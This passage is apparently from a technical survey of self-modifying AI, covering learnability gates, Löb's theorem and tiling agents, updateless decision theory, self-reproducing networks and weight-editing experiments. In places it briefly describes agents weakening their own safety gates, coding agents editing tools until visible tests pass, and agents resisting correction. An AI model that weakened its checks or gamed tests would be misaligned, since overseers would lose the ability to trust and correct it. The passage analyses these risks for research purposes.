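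Their main theorem concerns the union of all the families that the agent could reach through its own way of modifying itself. Learnability is preserved under self-modification if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough, because a family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but the union of infinitely many such families can have an infinite VC dimension.

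The mathematics is a classical theorem applied to a new object. The result concerns guarantees that hold for the worst possible source of examples. An agent that loses such a guarantee may still learn well in practice, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn much better than these guarantees predict. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability uses a utility function that directly rewards larger families. Without that reward, an agent that already fits ten examples perfectly gains nothing from a degree above 9, although it could still go higher as new examples arrive.

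The result doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Wang and colleagues' agent considers only its immediate utility. A realistic agent that could foresee the later loss of learning would count it against the change. Real systems can rarely foresee such a loss, and they often resemble the short-sighted agent, as when a coding agent keeps editing its tools until the visible tests pass.

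To preserve learnability, Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every change must pass:

1. The new rule must make fewer errors on a separate set of validation examples. The improvement must be at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error rate and the true one, and τ is a chosen margin. The 2 is there because both the old and the new measurement could be off.
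2. The new family must lie within a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is below a limit set by the amount of data.

With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the larger family has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 2%, the agent can make at most ten changes. The second gate is harder to build because nobody can easily calculate the capacity of a real agent that edits its code, memory and tools together. The proof also assumes that all examples come from one unchanging source, but an agent's actions in the world affect what it sees next.

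*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training. Training on human feedback, or on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, also relies on a finite number of examples. If an agent's self-modifications have made the reachable family too large, it may behave well on those examples without generalising to others. The theorem doesn't imply this failure, because losing a worst-case guarantee doesn't mean that the training will fail. The failure would also differ from the obstacle that Everitt and colleagues describe, where the agent resists correction because its goals give it reason to.

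The two gates work only if the agent does not alter them, and an agent that would gain utility from a forbidden change has a reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit. The last option needs a further gate to check those changes, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

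## Whether an agent can trust its successor, from 2013

Like a gate that can approve its own replacement, any agent that replaces its decision-making part has to judge whether the new part will decide well. A Gödel machine faces this problem when it considers a new proof searcher. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids it because their model lets the agent calculate exactly how its later self would respond to every observation.

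An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot do that calculation. Anyone who could predict a stronger chess player's every move could play equally well, but a weaker player can still be confident that the stronger one will win. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name honours the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New report* (2015), such reasoning matters because the outcome of an intelligence explosion would depend on it.

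Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, had already posed the problem for agents that act only on what they can prove. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct design for such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

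### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, just as Turing encoded machines, so "T proves P" is itself a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write it □P. The principle that whatever T proves is true then becomes □P → P, for every statement P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved:

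If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can prove P itself. For example, it can prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. It cannot prove the same statement about 2 + 2 = 5. That statement is still true, because T never proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

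1. Suppose T proves □P → P but does not prove P.
2. Then T with the extra axiom "not P" is also consistent, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of P. Call this system T′.
3. T′ proves both □P → P and "not P", so it proves that T does not prove P.
4. T′ can repeat the reasoning of step 2, so it proves that T′ is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

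### The obstacle, line by line

Suppose an agent A looks after a greenhouse, and its goal G is that the greenhouse never freezes. A takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is to build a successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. Write *b* → G for "if B takes action *b*, then G". The direct argument for building B runs as follows:

1. A may build B only if T proves that building B leads to G.
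2. A knows B's design, so T proves that B takes an action *b* only if □(*b* → G).
3. This tells A that a proof exists, but A needs the conclusion of that proof. T must therefore prove □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).
4. A cannot foresee which action B will choose, so it needs line 3 for every action open to B.
5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves *b* → G for every one of these actions, including turning off the heating in January.

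T can prove that last statement only if turning off the heating is harmless or T can prove in advance that B won't do it. In the first case, B's judgement doesn't matter. In the second, A needs the foresight it was supposed to do without. The direct argument therefore fails whenever B's choices matter and A can't predict them.

If B were a thermostat that turned the heating on at 5 °C, A could trace what it would do and prove that the greenhouse would not freeze. The obstacle arises when A tries to approve B based on how B reasons, without checking each of B's decisions.

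### A descending chain

A can supply line 3 if its own system is stronger than B's. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀. The agent using T₀ cannot approve a further successor in this way.

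A designer who starts with T₁₀₀ gets a hundred generations of successors, which may be enough for a limited task. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* treats proof-based tiling as fairly well understood for finite chains of AIs that each write the next. But an agent meant to keep improving would have to fix the number of generations at the start, and each generation would be able to prove less than its parent.

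The chain resembles von Neumann's series of ever simpler machine tools, but has a different cause. A has a complete description of B and may have all the equipment it needs, so only its rule for approving actions prevents it from building B.

Neither a quine nor von Neumann's machine has to prove anything about its offspring. By the recursion theorem, A could obtain its own text and print an exact copy of itself, including system T, but it would lack a proof that the copy's decisions will serve G. Myhill's theorem-proving machines build stronger offspring, but under A's rule they would have no proof that they should trust the added axiom. The Löbian obstacle limits which offspring a machine can justifiably approve, not which it can build, so it doesn't contradict any result about self-reproduction.

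### Keeping the same system

The obvious remedy, adding an axiom to T stating that everything the enlarged system proves is true, makes the system inconsistent. The axiom can refer to the system that contains it by the same kind of self-reference that a quine uses. With the axiom, the enlarged system proves □P → P for every P, so by Löb's theorem it proves every P, including that 2 + 2 = 5.

The procrastination paradox shows what goes wrong when an agent trusts itself this freely. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually, and it waits whenever it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If it waits now, the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a still later version will. An agent that trusts its later proofs concludes that some version will press the button in either case, so it waits. Every version reasons the same way, so none presses the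 button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions that avoid the obstacle by weakening this trust.

One approach lets the chain of successors continue forever, though each system is weaker than the one before. System number *n* contains the axioms "if the first *n* proofs in set theory contain no contradiction, then whatever system *n* + 1 proves is true". Each system can check its own condition by going through *n* proofs, so it can trust the next system. The chain never runs out if set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe. But no system in the chain can prove that the condition holds for every *n*, because that would prove set theory consistent. An agent in the chain can therefore approve its successor but cannot prove that the chain has no end.

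The other construction, which Fallenstein devised and called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, together with a limited form of trust:

if the system proves P(κ), and κ > 0, then P(κ − 1)

This axiom is safe for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so everything the system proves is true when κ is 0. The axiom is therefore true when κ is 1, so everything the system proves is also true when κ is 1. The same reasoning applies to each higher value in turn.

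Suppose A now acts only if it can prove that the greenhouse will not freeze for κ days, starting today. It considers building B, which will take over tomorrow under the same rule. If κ is 0, A has nothing to prove. Otherwise, A proves directly that today is safe. Tomorrow B will act only if it can prove that the next κ days are safe, and from this A may conclude that the first κ − 1 of them are. Together with today, that makes κ days. A can therefore approve B, and B can approve its own successor by the same argument.

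The construction limits the goals the agents can pursue. Because κ may be 0, the system never proves that κ is greater than 0, so A cannot conclude from B's proofs that the greenhouse will never freeze. It can conclude only the version of that statement that includes κ. The construction does prevent procrastination, because an agent that must have the button pressed within κ steps has to allow for κ being 0. It must therefore press the button immediately and can never leave a task of this form to its successor.

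People have kept looking for small repairs. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts a successor only if the successor is provably safe. The program cannot prove itself safe, because it would have to prove that every provably safe program is safe. In the post, a small change to the rule lets the program trust itself again.

### The objection that real agents do not act on proofs

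Nobody has built a capable AI system that acts only on proofs, and people choose successors without proving anything about them. A system that relies on experience never needs to prove □P → P, so Löb's theorem does not limit which successors it can build. Defenders of the research have given several replies to this objection.

One reply concerns reliability. Suppose a system will modify itself a billion times, and any bad modification could be permanent. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per modification must be at most about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing cannot establish such a low rate, but a formal proof might. The arithmetic is right, but a proof from false axioms gives no protection, and nobody knows the axioms of the real world with that much certainty. The reply also depends on the system making a billion separate, irreversible changes. Each change could carry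 a much higher risk if the system changed itself rarely or if people could restore it from a backup.

Tiling research began with the idea that a fixed checker should demand a proof of safety for every change. This works as long as the checker stays fixed, but an obstacle appears when the agent tries to replace it with one that reasons equally well. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024), a project proposal by former MIRI researcher Abram Demski, therefore preferred to study systems whose learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level". The reply there was that without understanding the learned algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

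The best reply is that even if agents don't rely on proofs, an agent that reasons with probabilities still has to decide whether to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. Researchers started with logic because it had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so a probabilistic agent might succeed where A fails. In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter drops the Löbian approach altogether, arguing that results about probabilities can be strong enough and that maximising expected value describes agents better than proving a safety condition for every action.

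### Self-trust in logical induction

A probabilistic agent first needs a way to have beliefs about itself. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein supplied one with reflective oracles, which let an agent form hypotheses about itself and agents like it. The oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation. Such a device seems infeasible, and an agent that had one would not need Vingean reflection, since it could look up what its successor would do.

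Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does not need this foresight. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has worked out whether they are true. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. For example, if nobody has calculated the trillionth digit of a number such as π, the price of "this digit is 7" should be about 10 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

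Let ℙₙ(P) be the price of the statement P on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. The self-trust result is roughly that, for large *n*,

ℙₙ( P | ℙₘ(P) > *p* ) ≳ *p*

The reasoner should already give P a probability of about 90% or more, supposing that its price for P will be above 90% on day *m*. If its prices kept breaking this rule, a trader could profit from the difference between current and later prices. The exact theorem blurs the threshold *p* (90% here) slightly to handle statements that refer to their own price, such as "the price of this statement on day *m* will be below 90%".

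A logical inductor thus trusts its later judgement without predicting it, whereas A could not trust T's proofs in this way. It avoids Löb's theorem because it never treats its later beliefs as certain to be true. But the guarantee applies only in the limit. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

Trusting a successor's beliefs is different from trusting its actions, because it may predict the world accurately but pursue another goal. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions one limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked with Demski, for agents that base their decisions on logical induction. *Probabilistic Tiling* sets out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would tile, and a logical inductor meets some of them in the limit. The paper includes a warning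 that its proof may contain serious errors.

### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition applies equally to an agent's trust in its later self, people's trust in an AI system, and an AI system's trust in people whose decisions it might interfere with.

This is a demanding standard for a theory of decision. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, the policy of paying is worth

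½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After seeing heads, however, an agent that considers only the world it is now in has nothing to gain by paying. Both causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories, recommend refusing. Before the flip, an agent that followed either theory would therefore prefer to turn itself into one that pays, so neither theory tiles.

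Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this. It selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of the theory.

The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. Its theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends only on how it behaves. For every policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and has no later decisions to trust.

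The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and has to form beliefs about its other choices, which can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self will choose green with probability *q*, it expects $10*q* from green and $5(1 − *q*) from red, so it chooses red whenever *q* is below one third. Such an agent would gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1.

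The main theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It also assumes that each self-modification fixes only one future response and triggers no further modifications. The proof then proceeds in four steps:

1. Forcing the later self to take a certain action is worth exactly as much as acting normally now and having the later self choose that action unprompted.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of present and later actions.
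3. The agent expects its later self to choose its half of the best pair, even though it doesn't know which action that is.
4. Leaving the later self alone is therefore worth at least as much as forcing it.

Step 3 serves the same purpose here that □P → P served for A. The agent knows only that its later self will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, so the result qualifies as Vingean reflection, unlike the theorem about UDT 1.1. But the step requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They admit that this assumption almost violates the requirement that an agent should not have to foresee its successor's choices.

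The theorem does not rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent to it. Each action of a UDT agent depends on beliefs about the policy that contains that action. This looks circular, but Demski and colleagues resolve the circularity with a quine.

Later work relaxes the assumptions one at a time. Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent could communicate, according to Demski's writing notes (2025). In the first paper, self-modifying actions form a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the second, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the situation of a real machine, which could damage itself by accident.

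*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move problem. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most the same ε. For an agent that learns from repeated rounds, the average error shrinks towards zero, but the version with the fewest assumptions about the environment requires the agent to try every relevant pair of actions infinitely often. This requirement suits a game with a few harmless moves much better than a world in which one action could destroy the agent.

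These theorems also inherit a difficulty from updateless decision theory. Under that theory, actions are judged by the beliefs the agent had before it learned anything, so someone has to supply those beliefs. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) describes this as a real drawback and asks, for example, which mathematical truths the initial beliefs should include. Demski and colleagues consider even the improved theorems they hope for "woefully unrealistic". So far, the research has replaced an impossible demand, that a system prove its own soundness, with assumptions that are possible but very strong.

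### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats trusting a successor as part of robust delegation, one of the problems an agent faces because it belongs to the world it acts on. The paper contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and the game can affect him only through the screen. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Most formal models, including AIXI, describe agents like Alexei. Emmy has no clear boundary between herself and her surroundings, she is smaller than the world she has to understand, and parts of her may work against each other.

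Emmy and von Neumann's machine are both made of the same kind of parts as the things they work on. A cellular automaton models such a world exactly, because one rule governs both the machine and everything around it. The two share this setting, but the argument about delegation does not use the universal constructor. The obstacles to delegation come from logic, above all Löb's theorem. Building offspring is only analogous to delegation, because von Neumann's machine has no goal that its offspring could serve well or badly.

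The regress of plans within plans also returns in a harder form, because a complete model of Emmy's world would include Emmy and her model. Von Neumann's solution of copying the description is enough for reproduction, but Emmy wants to use her model to make predictions. If she simulates herself to find out what she will do, the simulation has to simulate itself in turn.

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021) considers an enormous cellular automaton grid where someone chooses the starting pattern in a small area and the rest starts in a random state. He asks whether some small pattern could reliably steer the whole grid into a chosen form, such as a giant smiley face. He suggests that such a pattern would have to be something like an AI, which would make it possible to study agency without assuming in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins.

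Small patterns in the Game of Life can compute and can direct the construction of much larger ones. Their influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a pattern at one edge of a region a million cells wide needs at least about a million steps to steer the whole region. It also can't be designed to reach every exact configuration. A 100-by-100 pattern has only 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible starting states, while a 1,000-by-1,000 region has 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ configurations, including Gardens of Eden, which no earlier configuration can produce. The target therefore has to be something that many configurations would satisfy, such as a smiley face.

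The known replicators do not show that steering is possible, because they work in empty space. A random region is full of debris that would send gliders in all directions, and a steering pattern would have to find this debris and clear it without being hit. In the Game of Life, the only way to detect an object is to send something into it and see what comes back, and the collision may set off a new burst of activity. Von Neumann avoided this difficulty by giving his constructor a passive tape and an empty building site.

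Löb's theorem does not apply to Flint's question because the pattern does not need to prove or approve anything. The link to AI is a conjecture. A pattern might produce the smiley face by clearing its surroundings with a fixed routine, as a growing crystal pushes impurities aside, without modeling the region or being able to pursue a different target.

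## Neural networks and the theory of self-description, from 2018

Von Neumann could identify the description in his machine because he had designed it as a separate part. Nobody designs the inside of a trained neural network this way, but the obvious candidate for its description is its weights, the learned numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each layer. A file of weights resembles a passive tape in that any computer can copy it without interpreting it. But no constructor follows the file to build something else. Software loads the weights and multiplies by them, so they fix the network's behaviour directly, much as a program's text does in Tierra. The network normally receives only words or images, so it cannot read its own weights.

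What counts as the description therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system:

| System | Candidate for the description | What reproduction requires |
|---|---|---|
| the network alone | the weights | the network outputs its own weights |
| the network with its software | the file of weights | the software copies the file |
| the network with its training process | the training program and its data | training produces a network that can supply both again |

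### Networks that output their own weights

A neural network alone faces a version of the regress of plans within plans, because it has more weights than it can output at once. A last layer with *A* inputs and *B* outputs has *AB* weights, which is more than the *B* values the network can output whenever *A* is greater than 1. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, avoided this by having the network output one weight at a time. The input specifies a weight's position in the network, and the output is a prediction of its value. Each of the 20,100 weights had its own input, connected to 100 units. These roughly two million connections had fixed random values, and the network did not have to reproduce them.

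Training reduced the total squared error

*L* = Σ ( *f*(*c*) − *w*(*c*) )²

where *w*(*c*) is the weight at position *c* and *f*(*c*) is the prediction. The target keeps moving, because every change to the weights also changes the right answers.

| Method | *L* | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| 100 rounds of ordinary training | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| training alternated with regeneration | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

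Regeneration replaces every weight with the network's own prediction of it. Used alone, it drives all the weights to zero, which gives a perfect but trivial quine, since a network of zeros outputs zero everywhere. Alternating regeneration with training kept the weights at an ordinary size.

Chang and Lipson also trained a network both to recognise handwritten digits and to predict its own weights. It classified 90.41% of new images correctly, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only to recognise digits. With longer training, the network's error on the digits levelled off, but its error in predicting its own weights rose sharply.

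*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such networks depend on outside machinery for both training and replication. The networks also copy themselves inexactly, so it matters whether the errors grow. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) uses a definition by Gabor and colleagues that allows for error. The network takes in its own weights one at a time and outputs a replacement for each. If every replacement is within ε of the original, the network is an ε-fixpoint.

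Even if ε is small, later generations may copy less accurately. Suppose each act of copying multiplies the inherited error by *r* and adds a new error of 0.0065. If *r* is 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.013. If *r* is 1.5, it passes 1 after 11 generations. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chang and Lipson's networks became "infertile" after some generations. In 2021 Randazzo and colleagues trained networks whose copying pulls slightly wrong weights back towards the right values, which corresponds to an *r* below 1. They also let part of each network pass to its offspring unchanged.

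Networks can reproduce exactly if a designer sets their weights to whole numbers. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, built a fixed network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 that runs other networks stored as data. One stored network, a constructor of 143 two-input units, reads a description, builds the network it describes, copies the description and hands over control. Norton proved with the proof checker Rocq that when the constructor starts with its own description, it rebuilds itself bit for bit in every generation. Each unit compares a whole number with a threshold, so a disturbance smaller than ½ has no effect. Marletto saw this advantage in discrete values. The fixed network is equivalent to a cellular automaton's rule and is not copied.

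### Networks that change their own weights

Self-modification does not require a network to list its weights. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber proposed a self-referential weight matrix, which changes itself while it runs. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived the idea in a practical form. At each step, the matrix *W* turns the input into an answer and also into two vectors, *k* and *q*, and a learning rate β. Leaving aside some rescaling, the new matrix is

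*W*′ = *W* + β ( *Wq* − *Wk* ) *k*ᵀ

If *k* has length 1, then *W*′*k* = *Wk* + β(*Wq* − *Wk*), so the matrix's response to *k* moves towards its response to *q*. Ordinary training sets only the starting matrix. The matrix then modifies itself using its own responses, without any description of itself. It can't change the update formula.

Pedersen and colleagues combine self-modification with reproduction in a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for other networks. During reproduction, software first copies the parent exactly, and the parent then generates random changes to add to the copy. A fixed random output layer again handles the number of weights. The size of the changes depends on the parent's weights, so offspring inherit a mutation rate. In one test, the hypernetworks produced controllers that balance a pole on a cart. The experimenters swapped left and right after 600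 generations and swapped them back after 1,000, and the population recovered within a few generations.

### A description that training follows

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, treated the training process as part of the organism. The description is a 1,791-byte text that Hintze calls the genome. A computer running the genome as a program builds a small language model with about 1.2 million weights and trains it on the genome. Given a fixed opening phrase, the trained model outputs the genome, and the cycle can begin again. The system uses the text once as instructions and once as data to copy, as von Neumann's design does. The weights are part of the body, which each generation builds anew.

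Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring texts were exact copies. The errors in the others broke the program. Mutations can be inherited. When Hintze added comments, which the program ignores, a harmless error in one text's comment appeared in all 20 of that text's offspring. In a population of 100 that started from a deliberately poor copier, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, mainly because of two errors that each deleted a line break between settings.

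Hintze then reversed the arrangement and made the weights the inherited part. Each model now wrote a program that copied the model's weights with small random changes. The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. In 400 populations, accuracy rose from 50% to an average of 57–60% at best and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve survived by accidentally turning the instruction that mutated the weights into a comment, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

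A lineage with a text genome found a perfect table in 107 steps, because its training program was designed to vary only the part of the text that held the table. This supports Taylor's point that a description can have a section that mutates without endangering reproduction. The two experiments also used different methods to select parents, so the separate section may not explain the whole difference in results.

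### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues ask whether self-improvement has a threshold like the one von Neumann conjectured for construction. In their account, a self-improving system needs a model of how it works, just as a self-reproducing machine needs a description of how to build itself. They call the required ability introspection, meaning that a program can simulate itself, and make no claim about consciousness.

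Their self-improving program repeats four steps:

1. It recovers its own text.
2. It simulates that text for at most *T* steps.
3. An evaluator *V* assesses the record of the simulation.
4. A modifier *M* uses the assessment to produce a new text, which runs next.

The "introspection threshold conjecture" is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. Zhang and colleagues add that the architecture does not guarantee better performance, which also depends on *V*, *M* and the goal.

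Their main argument misapplies the recursion theorem. Let *g*(*x*) be the text that steps 2 to 4 produce from the text *x*. They use the fixed-point form to obtain a program ω with

{ω}(*y*) = {*g*(ω)}(*y*)

and conclude that running ω amounts to simulating, evaluating and modifying ω. But the equation says only that ω and its modified version behave alike. Since their appendix measures performance by the function a program computes, ω is a program that the modifier fails to improve.

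The own-code form gives the required result. With *Q*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*), it supplies a program *e* such that {*e*}(*y*) = *g*(*e*), so *e* outputs a modified version of its own text. The appendix doesn't use this form either. It assumes as an axiom that each program consists of a body *H* and a description φ(*H*), from which the program can recover its whole text. A quine shows how to satisfy this axiom, so the mistake is repairable.

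The appendix then proves a completeness theorem, under which some series of modifications leads from any program of this kind to any possible program text. In the proof, the program carries the target text as data and outputs it at the last step. But a program's own *V* and *M* determine its only successor, so the theorem holds only if someone can choose other operators. It doesn't describe what a given program can reach. Reaching a chosen text is also easy without introspection, since a program that only prints that text does so in one step.

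Zhang and colleagues infer from completeness that no safety rule is secure if it is in text that the program can rewrite, so something outside the program must enforce it. That is a sensible precaution, but a given program would not necessarily make the rewrites that remove the rule, even though they are possible.

### Whether self-improvement requires a self-model

The claim of necessity rests on another theorem, about "complete directed self-modification". A system has this property if it can work out and carry out any edit to any part of its text, and can still do so afterwards. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a system must contain a body, a description of the body and an interpreter, provided that nobody supplies its text from outside:

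1. One possible edit changes nothing, and its result is the system's entire text.
2. The system must therefore be able to produce its entire text.
3. A finite text cannot contain a complete literal copy of itself as one of its parts.
4. The system must therefore generate its text from a shorter stored description.

Step 2 assumes that a system edits itself by writing out a whole new text. A program that overwrites its own memory can instead change one symbol and leave the rest alone, so for it the empty edit changes nothing. The appendix discusses this kind of editing elsewhere, but the proof does not cover it. The definition is also too strong to satisfy literally, because a system would have to remain able to edit itself even after an edit that erased its editing routine.

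Even a sound version would not establish the conjecture, because improvement requires far less than the ability to write anything anywhere. Evolution is the clearest counterexample. Bacteria inherit a description, but they have become better adapted without simulating themselves. Hintze's population improved through copying errors, and Avida's programs became more complex when the experimenters rewarded calculation.

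Zhang and colleagues exclude blind mutation because the system does not compute the changes, and they assign it to von Neumann's degenerative region. This misplaces the boundary, because von Neumann put self-reproducing machines above the threshold and expected growth to come from random changes to their tapes. One can reserve "autonomous self-improvement" for systems that choose their own changes, but then part of the conclusion is true by definition. It is more plausible to claim only that a system with no outside test of its changes needs some way to predict their effects.

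Recent experiments on language models that edit weights bear on this. In Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Self-WSP*, a model with 0.8 billion weights saw statistics and sample values from parts of its own network and proposed edits. Software kept an edit if the edited model solved more practice problems. The best results were large:

| Test | Before | Best edited model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11.8% | 62.2% |
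| MATH500, harder problems | 7.0% | 32.2% |

The model showed little understanding of its edits. It described one of the best as undoing a multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by that number again. In one set of runs, random edits with the same budget did as well on GSM8K (32.8% against 31.9%), though they found no improvement on MATH500. An editor that always kept its original weights did about as well on average as one that edited itself, so there was no clear sign that the model got better at improving itself. Most of the gain came from the software's selection of edits. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also warns that a successful edit may come from search instead of understanding.

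A larger model seems to have relied more on analysis. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model tools to run code on its weights, read its internal activity and test its edits. Many of its wrong answers came from repeating itself until it ran out of space. Its best edit reduced this failure and raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Under similar conditions, a 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and models with 4 and 9 billion weights broke the copies they edited. With so few sessions per size, this is only weak evidence that the ability depends on scale. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

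In both experiments, software gave the model its weights, which Zhang and colleagues would count as outside help. Tierra's ancestor isn't self-contained by that standard either, because the simulated processor lets it read its own instructions. Another of their doubts was that a model's weights are far too many to fit into the text it can read at once. The experiments answer this, because a program can examine a large file piece by piece.

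### What models can find out about themselves

A system can read a network's weights without knowing what they do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of other, much smaller networks. It correctly identified all 10 untrained networks, and in 14 of 20 attempts it named the Atari game that a network had learned. But when asked which language three networks had been trained on, it guessed a likely answer, "English", in all 15 runs, though only one of the networks had learned English.

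Models may also learn about themselves without reading their weights. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own states if they can learn about them in a way that an observer cannot. The evidence that language models have such access is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model predicted better, even though the second had been trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities that each model assigned to those sentences. A model's own answers matched its probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

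One can easily mistake a model's inferences about itself for introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Later work found that the model was relying on surface cues in the sentence, which any reader could use.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out such cues by changing a model's internal activity directly. He added the pattern of activity associated with a known concept and asked the model about its state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what tests of this kind show. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal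 activity from an unusual input, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd. In another test, models seemed able to predict labels derived from their internal states, but simple classifiers given only the input did equally well.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. That is a fair summary. Even the positive results concern a model's behaviour or momentary activity, and none shows a model recovering anything like φ(*H*). Zhang and colleagues also note that a single pass through a standard language model has a fixed depth, which limits how much it can simulate. Writing out intermediate steps partly removes this limit, but a model's written account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced it.

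### Model collapse

Zhang and colleagues also connect von Neumann's degenerative region with model collapse, the loss of quality when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in 2024. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that the tails of the original distribution disappear, so rare things are lost first.

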